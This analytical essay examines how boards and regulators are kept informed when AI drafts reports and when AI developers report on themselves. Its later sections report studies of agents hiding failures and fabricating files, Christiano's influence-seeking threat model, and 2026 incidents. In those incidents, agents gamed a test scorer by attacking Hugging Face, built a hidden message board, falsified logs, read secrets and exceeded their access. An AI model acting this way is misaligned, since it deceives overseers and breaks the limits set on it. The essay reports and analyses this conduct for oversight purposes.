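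Framing will probably get worse. A manager who once had time for two or three drafts of a difficult paper can now generate fifty and use a second model, set up to imitate a sceptical director, to pick the one likely to prompt the fewest questions. Every sentence in the chosen draft may be true. Directors can use the same tools to check what they are given, for example by having a model list every figure that was in the last paper and is missing from this one. That would catch a measure that management quietly dropped, but it would not have caught the dismissal figure that someone deleted at Wells Fargo, because that figure had appeared only in a draft.

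The delay before directors see results could shrink from two months to a day if the system alerts them as soon as results come in. But a part-time director who receives forty alerts a week will soon stop opening them, and then somebody will have to choose which alerts she gets.

### Fewer people who could object

Anyone who handled the facts on their way into the heater paper, from the technician to the chief executive's office, could have objected. If twelve people see the facts and each has a 10 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection is

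1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

If AI does most of the work and only two people see the facts, the chance that at least one of them objects is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. Each would need a 47 per cent chance of objecting for the pair to match the group of twelve.

Assuming that the twelve people act independently overstates the chance that one of them will object, because colleagues share a boss and a culture. Suppose that in half of all companies nobody dares to object, and that in the other half each person has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. The average chance per person is still 10 per cent, but at least one person now objects only 47 per cent of the time in a group of twelve, and 18 per cent of the time in a group of two. At Boeing, for instance, several of the FAA's authorised representatives knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, and apparently none of them reported it.

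The loss is still large under either assumption. It also continues after the report goes out, because employees who never see the facts can't take them to a regulator or a newspaper. Companies could recover some of the loss by having the AI system send anomalies straight to the audit committee. Unlike an employee, the system couldn't be deterred by the risk to its career, though management would normally configure it.

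### The same model on both sides

An overseer might use AI to check reports written by AI. Suppose one check misses 20 per cent of misleading reports. If a second check has the same miss rate and its errors are independent, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. But if the company's tool and the director's tool run on the same model, the second may miss the same reports as the first, and up to 20 per cent may get past both.

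Most pairs of checks will fall somewhere between these extremes. When each check misses a share p of the papers and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is 20 per cent and ρ is 0.5, they miss 12 per cent, three times what a board assuming independence would expect.

Directors may well use the same model as management. Among the Norwegian users who named a tool, 91 per cent named ChatGPT. Buying from a different developer should help, but how much is uncertain because developers train their models on much of the same text. A board could test this by removing an important fact from each of 100 old papers and checking whether each tool notices the omission. If each tool misses 20 omissions and both miss the same 11, rather than the 4 expected by chance, the correlation between their errors is (0.11 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.44.

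If three hundred firms write their filings with one product, a blind spot in that product will affect all the filings at once, and a regulator could not find it by comparing them.

### Logs and the people who contradict them

AI systems can keep much better records than people do. If an AI system had drafted the Wells Fargo presentation, a full log would contain the data the system opened, each draft, and the instruction to remove the number of dismissals.

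But somebody has to read the log, and the company usually controls it. Fenwick advises boards to set policies on how long AI tools keep information, because opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain it. A company may have lawful reasons to delete its logs after thirty days, but no witness will be left to supply the missing information. The log also won't include a phone call in which an executive told an assistant what to type.

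Organisations can also trust a computer's records too much, as the British Post Office did. Branches run by self-employed subpostmasters used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up the shortfalls, and around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. Some went to prison and some took their own lives. By 30 September 2026, about 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in redress.

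In July 2025 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that a number of employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make such errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". This finding does not address what the board was told. The inquiry's first volume covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest date for the rest of the report.

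The Post Office did have independent channels of information. In 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly reported the stories of seven subpostmasters. The outside forensic investigators Second Sight also examined the problem, but the Post Office dismissed them in 2015 and then spent more than £100 million fighting subpostmasters in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The law firm Freeths argues in *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) that the Post Office recorded the money it recovered as profit and did not ask why the numbers did not add up.

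A small error rate can do serious damage when an organisation treats every record as proof. Suppose a system wrongly shows a shortfall at one branch in a thousand each month. Across 10,000 branches, that is 120 false shortfalls a year. If it also detects 60 real thefts, two-thirds of the people it implicates are innocent. A board that sees only the total of 180 might think its controls are catching thieves, much as Wells Fargo's auditors found the dismissals reassuring.

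Horizon was ordinary software, so engineers could in principle trace its faults to lines of code, but a misleading AI summary may have no comparable fault to find. Directors therefore have even more reason to ask how often an AI system is wrong, and to hear from the people who dispute its output.

### Three causes of a slanted AI report

An AI system's reports may be slanted because management asked for it. At the heater company, a lawyer deleted "fire hazard" from one paper. If an AI system had a standing instruction to omit the phrase, it would be missing from every paper for years, including the drafts that reviewers see. A board can at least ask to read the system's instructions, whereas it could never read every email between a manager and his staff.

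Training can produce a slant that nobody requested. Developers shape their models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like answers that sound complete. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) contrasts persuading people with helping them find out what is true. Persuasion is easy to measure, so trial and error improves it quickly, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two by trying huge numbers of strategies. One of his examples is investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. A vendor that tuned its board-paper tool on directors' satisfaction scores would have a small version of the same problem, because directors can rate a paper's clarity on the spot but can't mark it down for an omission they don't know about.

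The most speculative cause is that the system has aims of its own. Christiano reasons that training searches through many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. If developers then favoured systems that seemed straightforward, they would reward the appearance of straightforwardness. Monitors can catch such a system only while they have some advantage over it in understanding, and if the monitors are also AI systems, their training puts them under the same selection pressure.

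Christiano doesn't claim to know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes it more likely. But training changes models gradually, so developers may get a model that does roughly the right thing before any model is sophisticated enough to pretend to. An influence-seeking system would write accurate board papers until inaccurate ones served it better. Directors could therefore learn very little from its good record, just as they learn little from a clean report that a troubled company would also have sent.

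Replies to the essay have mostly disputed its scope. One commenter thought there were too many routes to disaster for any single story to cover most of the risk. Another thought the wording led readers to overlook AI systems taking power by force. Clarke (2020) points out in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* that the part of the essay about persuasion and measurement leaves unclear why people could not later reverse the damage. This last objection applies well to companies, because a board can replace a reporting tool it distrusts, at least while the firm still employs people who can compile the figures without it.

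| Cause of the slant | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Management's instructions | The slant disappears when someone removes the instruction |
| Training that rewards pleasing readers | The same facts look worse in a paper for directors who say they want bad news |
| An aim of the system's own | The slant protects the system's access or continued use, and may not appear in tests |

A board could check in an afternoon whether instructions or a tendency to please readers affect what an AI system writes, by having the system rewrite an old paper several times. The board has no comparably simple test for hidden aims.

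### Experiments with agents that report on their own work

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a file reader or a web search, to carry out a task in several steps. When it finishes, it usually sends the user a report. Researchers can compare that report with the log of what the agent did, but boards and regulators can rarely check human managers' reports this way.

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 traded shares for a simulated firm that badly needed profits. GPT-4 received an insider tip and traded on it, although management disapproved of insider trading. It then gave its manager a different reason for the trade, without having been told to lie. The researchers had designed the scenario to create pressure to act this way, so the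 result shows that such behaviour was possible but is weak evidence of how common it was in ordinary work.

Later experiments used duller problems. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and then broke a tool or supplied the wrong file. They borrowed the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide failures from their superiors. Under their definition, it occurs when

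Φ(report) > Φ(log),

where Φ is 1 if the task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed.

| What went wrong | What counted as deception | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | Answering without mentioning it | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answering without mentioning it | 76% | 55–90% |
| Only a similarly named file would open | Using that file without saying so | 54% | 3–90% |
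| The agent had no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
| The file did not exist | Not reporting that it was missing | About 60% | 0–83% |

When a task involved a file that did not exist, the models fabricated one about 45 per cent of the time and gave no hint that it was synthetic. Some logs include a line such as "Dose found: None", followed by a report that gives a specific dose.

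Guo and colleagues retested three of the worst models without requiring a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list. The share of failures the agents left out fell from 88–95 per cent to 48–73 per cent. A board-paper template with a box for every figure could therefore encourage an agent to fill the box rather than report a failure. A short instruction not to guess, and to report anything unusual, lowered the same three models' average from about 75 to 35 per cent, which still leaves many failures concealed.

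These percentages apply only when something has already gone wrong. Suppose an agent looks up 400 figures for a board pack and 2 per cent of the lookups, or eight, fail. At a concealment rate of 35 per cent, the pack would contain about three figures with no basis, and directors could not tell from the pack itself which three they were.

Guo and colleagues think that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents treat error messages as minor glitches. Both explanations fit the evidence, since nobody instructed the agents to deceive or offered them anything for success. The experiment does not show that any agent had aims of its own. Its definition of deception doesn't require intent, so an agent that misunderstood an error message would count as deceptive. The logs that seem to show awareness come from ten cases the researchers selected.

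GPT-5's results suggest that developers can train some of this behaviour away. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, which describes its testing and safeguards, that it had worked to reduce deception in GPT-5. The model always reported that the nonexistent file was missing. Yet it left out 63 per cent of the failures to open a file, so the improvement did not carry over to every kind of task. GPT-5 also judged all 11 models, including itself. It marked itself harshly on several tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, but a human check would be better. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current ones behave.

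*DecepEval* (2026), a more recent benchmark, tests the effect of pressure by giving agents the same kinds of task with and without an inducement to deceive. Agents deceived more often with the inducement in all three types of task. In one case, an agent had to revoke login credentials. Its tools failed, and it correctly noted that it could not tell whether the credentials still worked, but it reported the job as complete. In another, an agent correctly diagnosed a software defect but, based on limited tests, overstated how much of the repair it had finished.

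*DecepEval* concludes that agents under pressure can deceive without making up facts. A report that a repair "passed its tests" may be literally true even if the agent ran only two of them. An auditor who checked each sentence of such a report would find as little wrong with it as with the heater paper. Researchers applied the pressure in these cases, but a manager could easily do the same by telling an agent that the safety review must be finished before Thursday's board meeting.

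None of these experiments placed an agent between management and a board. The agents described their own work to the person who had assigned it, whereas a system that drafts board papers would mostly describe other people's work to directors who had not assigned it. A closer test would give a system real company records that contain known problems, and compare the papers it drafts for executives with those it drafts for directors.

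### Can directors rely on AI in law?

Delaware's section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on certain people, such as officers and outside experts. A law-firm article on Mondaq argues that an AI system does not fit this list because it is not a "person" who can exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility. On this view, directors are protected only if they rely on the people who used and checked the AI. An article on JD Supra raises the same question about California's law, which also lists the kinds of people directors may rely on.

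Whether directors are protected when they rely on AI output probably depends on how it reached them. If the chief engineer uses AI to draft a safety paper, checks it and presents it as his own, directors are relying on an officer's report, and the protection should apply. A dashboard that updates itself without anyone approving it is a harder case. Directors could argue that it is one of the company's records, but a count of failed tests is more obviously a record than a model's opinion that the failures don't matter. The argument for protection is weakest when directors rely on chatbot summaries they generated themselves, because no officer presented the summaries and nobody selected the chatbot as the company's expert.

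Commentators mostly agree that directors can't rely on AI blindly, but they disagree about how much the law must change. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, asks whether AI requires radical changes in legal doctrine or is just another tool. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) treats AI monitoring as part of the reporting system that the Caremark duty already requires. Directors would have to make a good-faith effort to test and supervise the model, but they would not have to understand how it works. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) adds that they should periodically reassess their reliance on it. Montagnani and Passador (2026) would go further and have courts defer to directors only where AI assists human judgement rather than replaces it.

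If a board appoints a director who understands AI, the other directors might defer to that person and learn less about it themselves, according to a memo discussed in The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026).

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI oversight (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). When one does, section 141(e) may matter less than the commentary suggests. A company's charter exemption would usually protect a director who carelessly trusted a poor summary, even if section 141(e) did not. She would be in more danger if she knew that the tool had missed serious problems before and kept using it without checking.

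The director could also face more legal risk if the tool worked well. If she asks it which factory has the most overheating heaters and gets an alarming answer, the log will record what she knew and when. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise her not to ask. Courts could reduce this incentive not to ask by treating a director's questions as evidence of good faith, provided she followed up on the answers.

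## How are AI developers overseen through what they report about themselves?

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to the announcement quoted by Fortune (2023). OpenAI (2023) described this non-profit board as the governing body for everything the company did. The board had the power to remove Altman, but he was back within a week.

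The directors thought their chief executive was withholding information from them. A different problem appeared in 2026, when AI systems under test broke into other organisations' computers. In the best-documented case, the people running the company did not know about it.

### The dispute at OpenAI

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, alleged on a podcast in May 2024 that he had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. According to PYMNTS, she also alleged that Altman had not disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund and had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

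The ChatGPT example is the most memorable but probably the weakest. Companies release many products without consulting their boards, and an executive who thought of ChatGPT as a small release could have decided in good faith not to mention it to the board. The allegation about safety processes is more serious, because a director would have struggled to detect the error without asking the staff who ran those processes.

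The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for a special committee of the board. Its lawyers began in December 2023, after Altman's return, and examined 30,000 documents, according to Fortune (2024). They found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. They also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", in the words of OpenAI's summary. The directors had acted quickly, the lawyers found, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. According to OODA Loop (2024), Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, added that the old board had acted in good faith and that its concerns were not about product safety, security or finances.

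Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, were unmoved. They had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a "breakdown in trust" could mean either that the chief executive misled a director or that she misjudged him. OpenAI published its own summary of the review instead of the full report. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the company's summary when judging whether management misled the board, and they can't tell which of Toner's examples the lawyers accepted.

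The old board also had little evidence to present, which weakened its position. Its announcement gave no examples, employees protested, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, backed Altman. Directors who suspect their chief executive but depend on him for facts will struggle to convince others.

### Who knew, and when

The 2026 incidents involved AI agents, mostly during tests or training.

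| Incident | When it happened | When the developer understood it | How others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident at Google | May | Unclear | From a press report; Google confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI agents shared an unauthorised message board | From 12 May | One team saw signs in late May; the leaders of a security response on 5 July did not know | OpenAI described it at a conference on 5 August |
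| An OpenAI agent opened Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | Unclear | The Australian government learned on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | Mainly 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July |
| OpenAI agents took control of part of OpenAI's own systems | 13–19 July | 19 July | OpenAI described it at the same conference |

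Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were the likely cause. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI was, in Dye's terms, an uninformed manager, and if a regulator had asked it that day whether its models had attacked anyone, it could have sincerely said no.

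OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. In that first notice, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with disclosing and stopping the attack, and said that its own security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was accurate for the 19 July alert on OpenAI's own network, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face, which by then was public.

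People lower down at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the board, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

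OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders of the July response did not know that the message board existed or what the agents' messages meant. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This resembles the case of the technician's log. OpenAI said in July that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on its new controls. But even a completely honest briefing from the same leaders in early July would not have told the committee about the message board.

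Hugging Face found out quickly because it was watching its own servers. An organisation that doesn't notice an intrusion has to wait for the developer to tell it, and in the Medicare case the Australian government waited 84 days. Halfway through that period, on 28 July, OpenAI updated its notice to say that its review had so far found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. The review had found a small number of cases in which models used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services, and OpenAI promised to notify the owners.

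That statement may well have been true, but it covered only what the review had found so far. It also used the compromise of a whole platform as its standard for comparison, and opening some government files would probably not meet that standard. An official in Canberra reading the statement in July would have had no reason to ask about Medicare.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. One company's disclosure may have made it riskier for the others to stay silent, somewhat in line with Grossman's argument. They may also have searched their past records because they now knew what to look for.

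### Anthropic's index of its own research

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on how much of its research and development AI was doing. Its prototype index uses a scale from Epoch AI, an independent research group. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it is fully autonomous.

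By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records.

Anthropic acknowledged this, called the index a prototype, and stressed that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work the index measured. Even when Claude "leads," a person still chose the task and supervised it.

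It isn't obvious which way a company would want to slant such a figure. A high number may impress investors but alarm regulators, whereas the German banks gained from every low estimate. Honest error is the more immediate concern. Suppose 90 per cent of the work belongs at either "collaborates" or "leads", and the rating models mistake each level for the other one time in ten. If the models then put 26 per cent of the work at "leads", the true share led by Claude would be about 21 per cent.

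A steady error of that size doesn't fit the February figure, though. If half of the work had been collaborative then, the same error would have produced a figure of at least 5 per cent, but Anthropic reported less than 1 per cent. So the rise is probably mostly real, unless the raters or the records changed in between. The records might have changed, because an agent writes down everything it does, unlike two engineers talking at a desk. Outsiders could settle much of this by re-rating a few hundred tasks drawn at random from both months.

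The company published monitoring figures at the same time. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 out of a billion. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

If 1 per cent of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week contained a real problem, there would be 1,000 such cases a week, and at least 950 of them would be seen by an AI reviewer but not by a person. Nobody could read 100,000 transcripts, so some filtering is necessary. But an auditor who read a random 200 of those that did not reach a person would learn more about the monitoring than she could from the number of blocked actions, which, like the number of dismissals at Wells Fargo, includes only what the system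 caught.

Some of Anthropic's reporting choices made it look worse. It reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* explains that the company counted work as capability when it served safety and capability equally. This lowered the safety share, which suggests that Anthropic was not only trying to flatter itself.

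### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days on its premises over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They read, or had AI systems read, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

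In July, OpenAI wrote that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to a test. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August account gives both explanations. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that can already produce them.

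OpenAI set many of the terms. It limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board in May and most of the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the engagement. The researchers' private report to the company included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30.

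The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They are also unusually frank that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they were influenced by the concern that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who need to be invited back have some reason to be tactful even when they are unpaid. METR took no payment, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

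The selection of transcripts worked better than the terms of the arrangement suggest. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, it supplied a set of nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether this set was complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. If a tenth of the messages had come from missing agents, about ten of the 100 should have had no match. The researchers concluded that agents in the set produced well over 95 per cent of the message board's activity in that period, although parts of many transcripts were missing. A company's board could run the same test on any file that management says is complete.

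Most transcripts were too long for people to get through, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change under an innocent description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers caught no outright lies but could not rule them out. Their caution is reasonable, given that agents in experiments have concealed failed tasks from their users.

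The logs were not entirely reliable either. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts while testing ways to hide what they had done. The researchers judged the tampering they found to be minor and easy to spot. More successful tampering would be harder to find, but if it had happened, they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts as well. OpenAI's agents also read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials from its security-monitoring tool. A developer's internal records may therefore need protection from the AI systems they describe as well as from its managers.

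### Which remedies get past management?

Proposals for overseeing AI developers differ a good deal in how much they leave in the developer's hands.

| Remedy | Who can start it | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| EU request for information | European Commission | The wording of the answer |
| EU evaluation of a model | European Commission | The practical arrangements for access |
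| State subpoena | State attorney general | The first search for documents |
| Audit law (Illinois, SB 315) | The state, by requiring audits | Possibly the choice and pay of the auditor |
| Register of auditors (California, AB 1405) | Nobody, since a register does not begin an audit | What an auditor sees |
| White House accord | The companies that signed it | Whether to keep to it |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The invitation and the access |
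| Investigation like METR's | The developer | Dates, data and redactions |

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. The answers to an information request still come from management, though there is a penalty if they are wrong. An evaluation bypasses management, but it examines the model rather than the company. Testing the finished model would not have revealed the events inside OpenAI that the late-May warning was about.

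A subpoena can uncover that kind of fact, but only after someone suspects something. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

The effect of an audit law such as SB 315 will depend on the same details that mattered in Gujarat, such as who picks and pays the auditor. A register like the one in AB 1405 helps people check an auditor's identity or credentials, but certification did not stop auditors in Gujarat from filing false reports.

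The White House accord of September 2026 calls for developers to have internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company could stop answering its auditor's questions without breaking any law. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" earlier that month and rejected the idea of new rules. A binding federal version therefore looked unlikely.

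Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. This reverses delegated certification, in which a firm's own employees do checks on the regulator's behalf. Embedded evaluators would have one large advantage over METR's visits, which took place weeks after the attack, because they would be there before anything had gone wrong. They might have been present when a team first saw the message board. But the leaders of OpenAI's July response also had employees' access, and they missed it. Evaluators would need the raw alerts, time to read them, and some protection against the developer ending the arrangement after an awkward finding.

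Deadlines for notifying victims would help people in the Australian government's position. But if the deadline runs from when the developer understands what happened, a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had no duty to tell Hugging Face anything until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A deadline would need to come with a duty to monitor, and with penalties that run from the date of the incident if the developer should have noticed it.

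### The developers' case

Developers can fairly argue that nobody else could produce most of this information. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers to understand the data and relied on the company to assemble it. Without that help, inspectors would probably have spent their six days finding the files. The same was true of the engineer who simulated the heater, but AI systems change every few months, and the people who understand them mostly work for three or four companies.

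AI developers have also volunteered a good deal of information. OpenAI's 37-page technical report describes the warnings it missed, and the company disclosed that its training may have reinforced the agents' habit of probing systems they should not have been in. In September it committed to publishing regular reports on unexpected model behaviour and released six. Nobody outside OpenAI could easily have discovered the alert of 27 June. Wijk and colleagues describe the company as very forthcoming and think its cooperation sets a strong precedent. If regulators treated each admission as grounds for punishment, the company might well disclose less in its next report, as Zurn feared Boeing would.

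Security is a sound reason to withhold some details, because an account of an attack can teach others to repeat it, particularly before the affected companies have repaired the weakness. But it doesn't justify every omission. Hugging Face, the victim, published its own account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's, and included code and evidence from its systems. Forlini found OpenAI's report notably less technical and noted that it omitted the instructions the researchers had given the agents. OpenAI also cited intellectual property rather than security for several of its redactions to METR's report. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read all the withheld material without exposing it to attackers or competitors, so security is a much stronger reason to limit publication than to limit inspection.

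Voluntary disclosure also depends on the company knowing what to disclose. On 17 July, OpenAI's honesty would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about OpenAI's own data.
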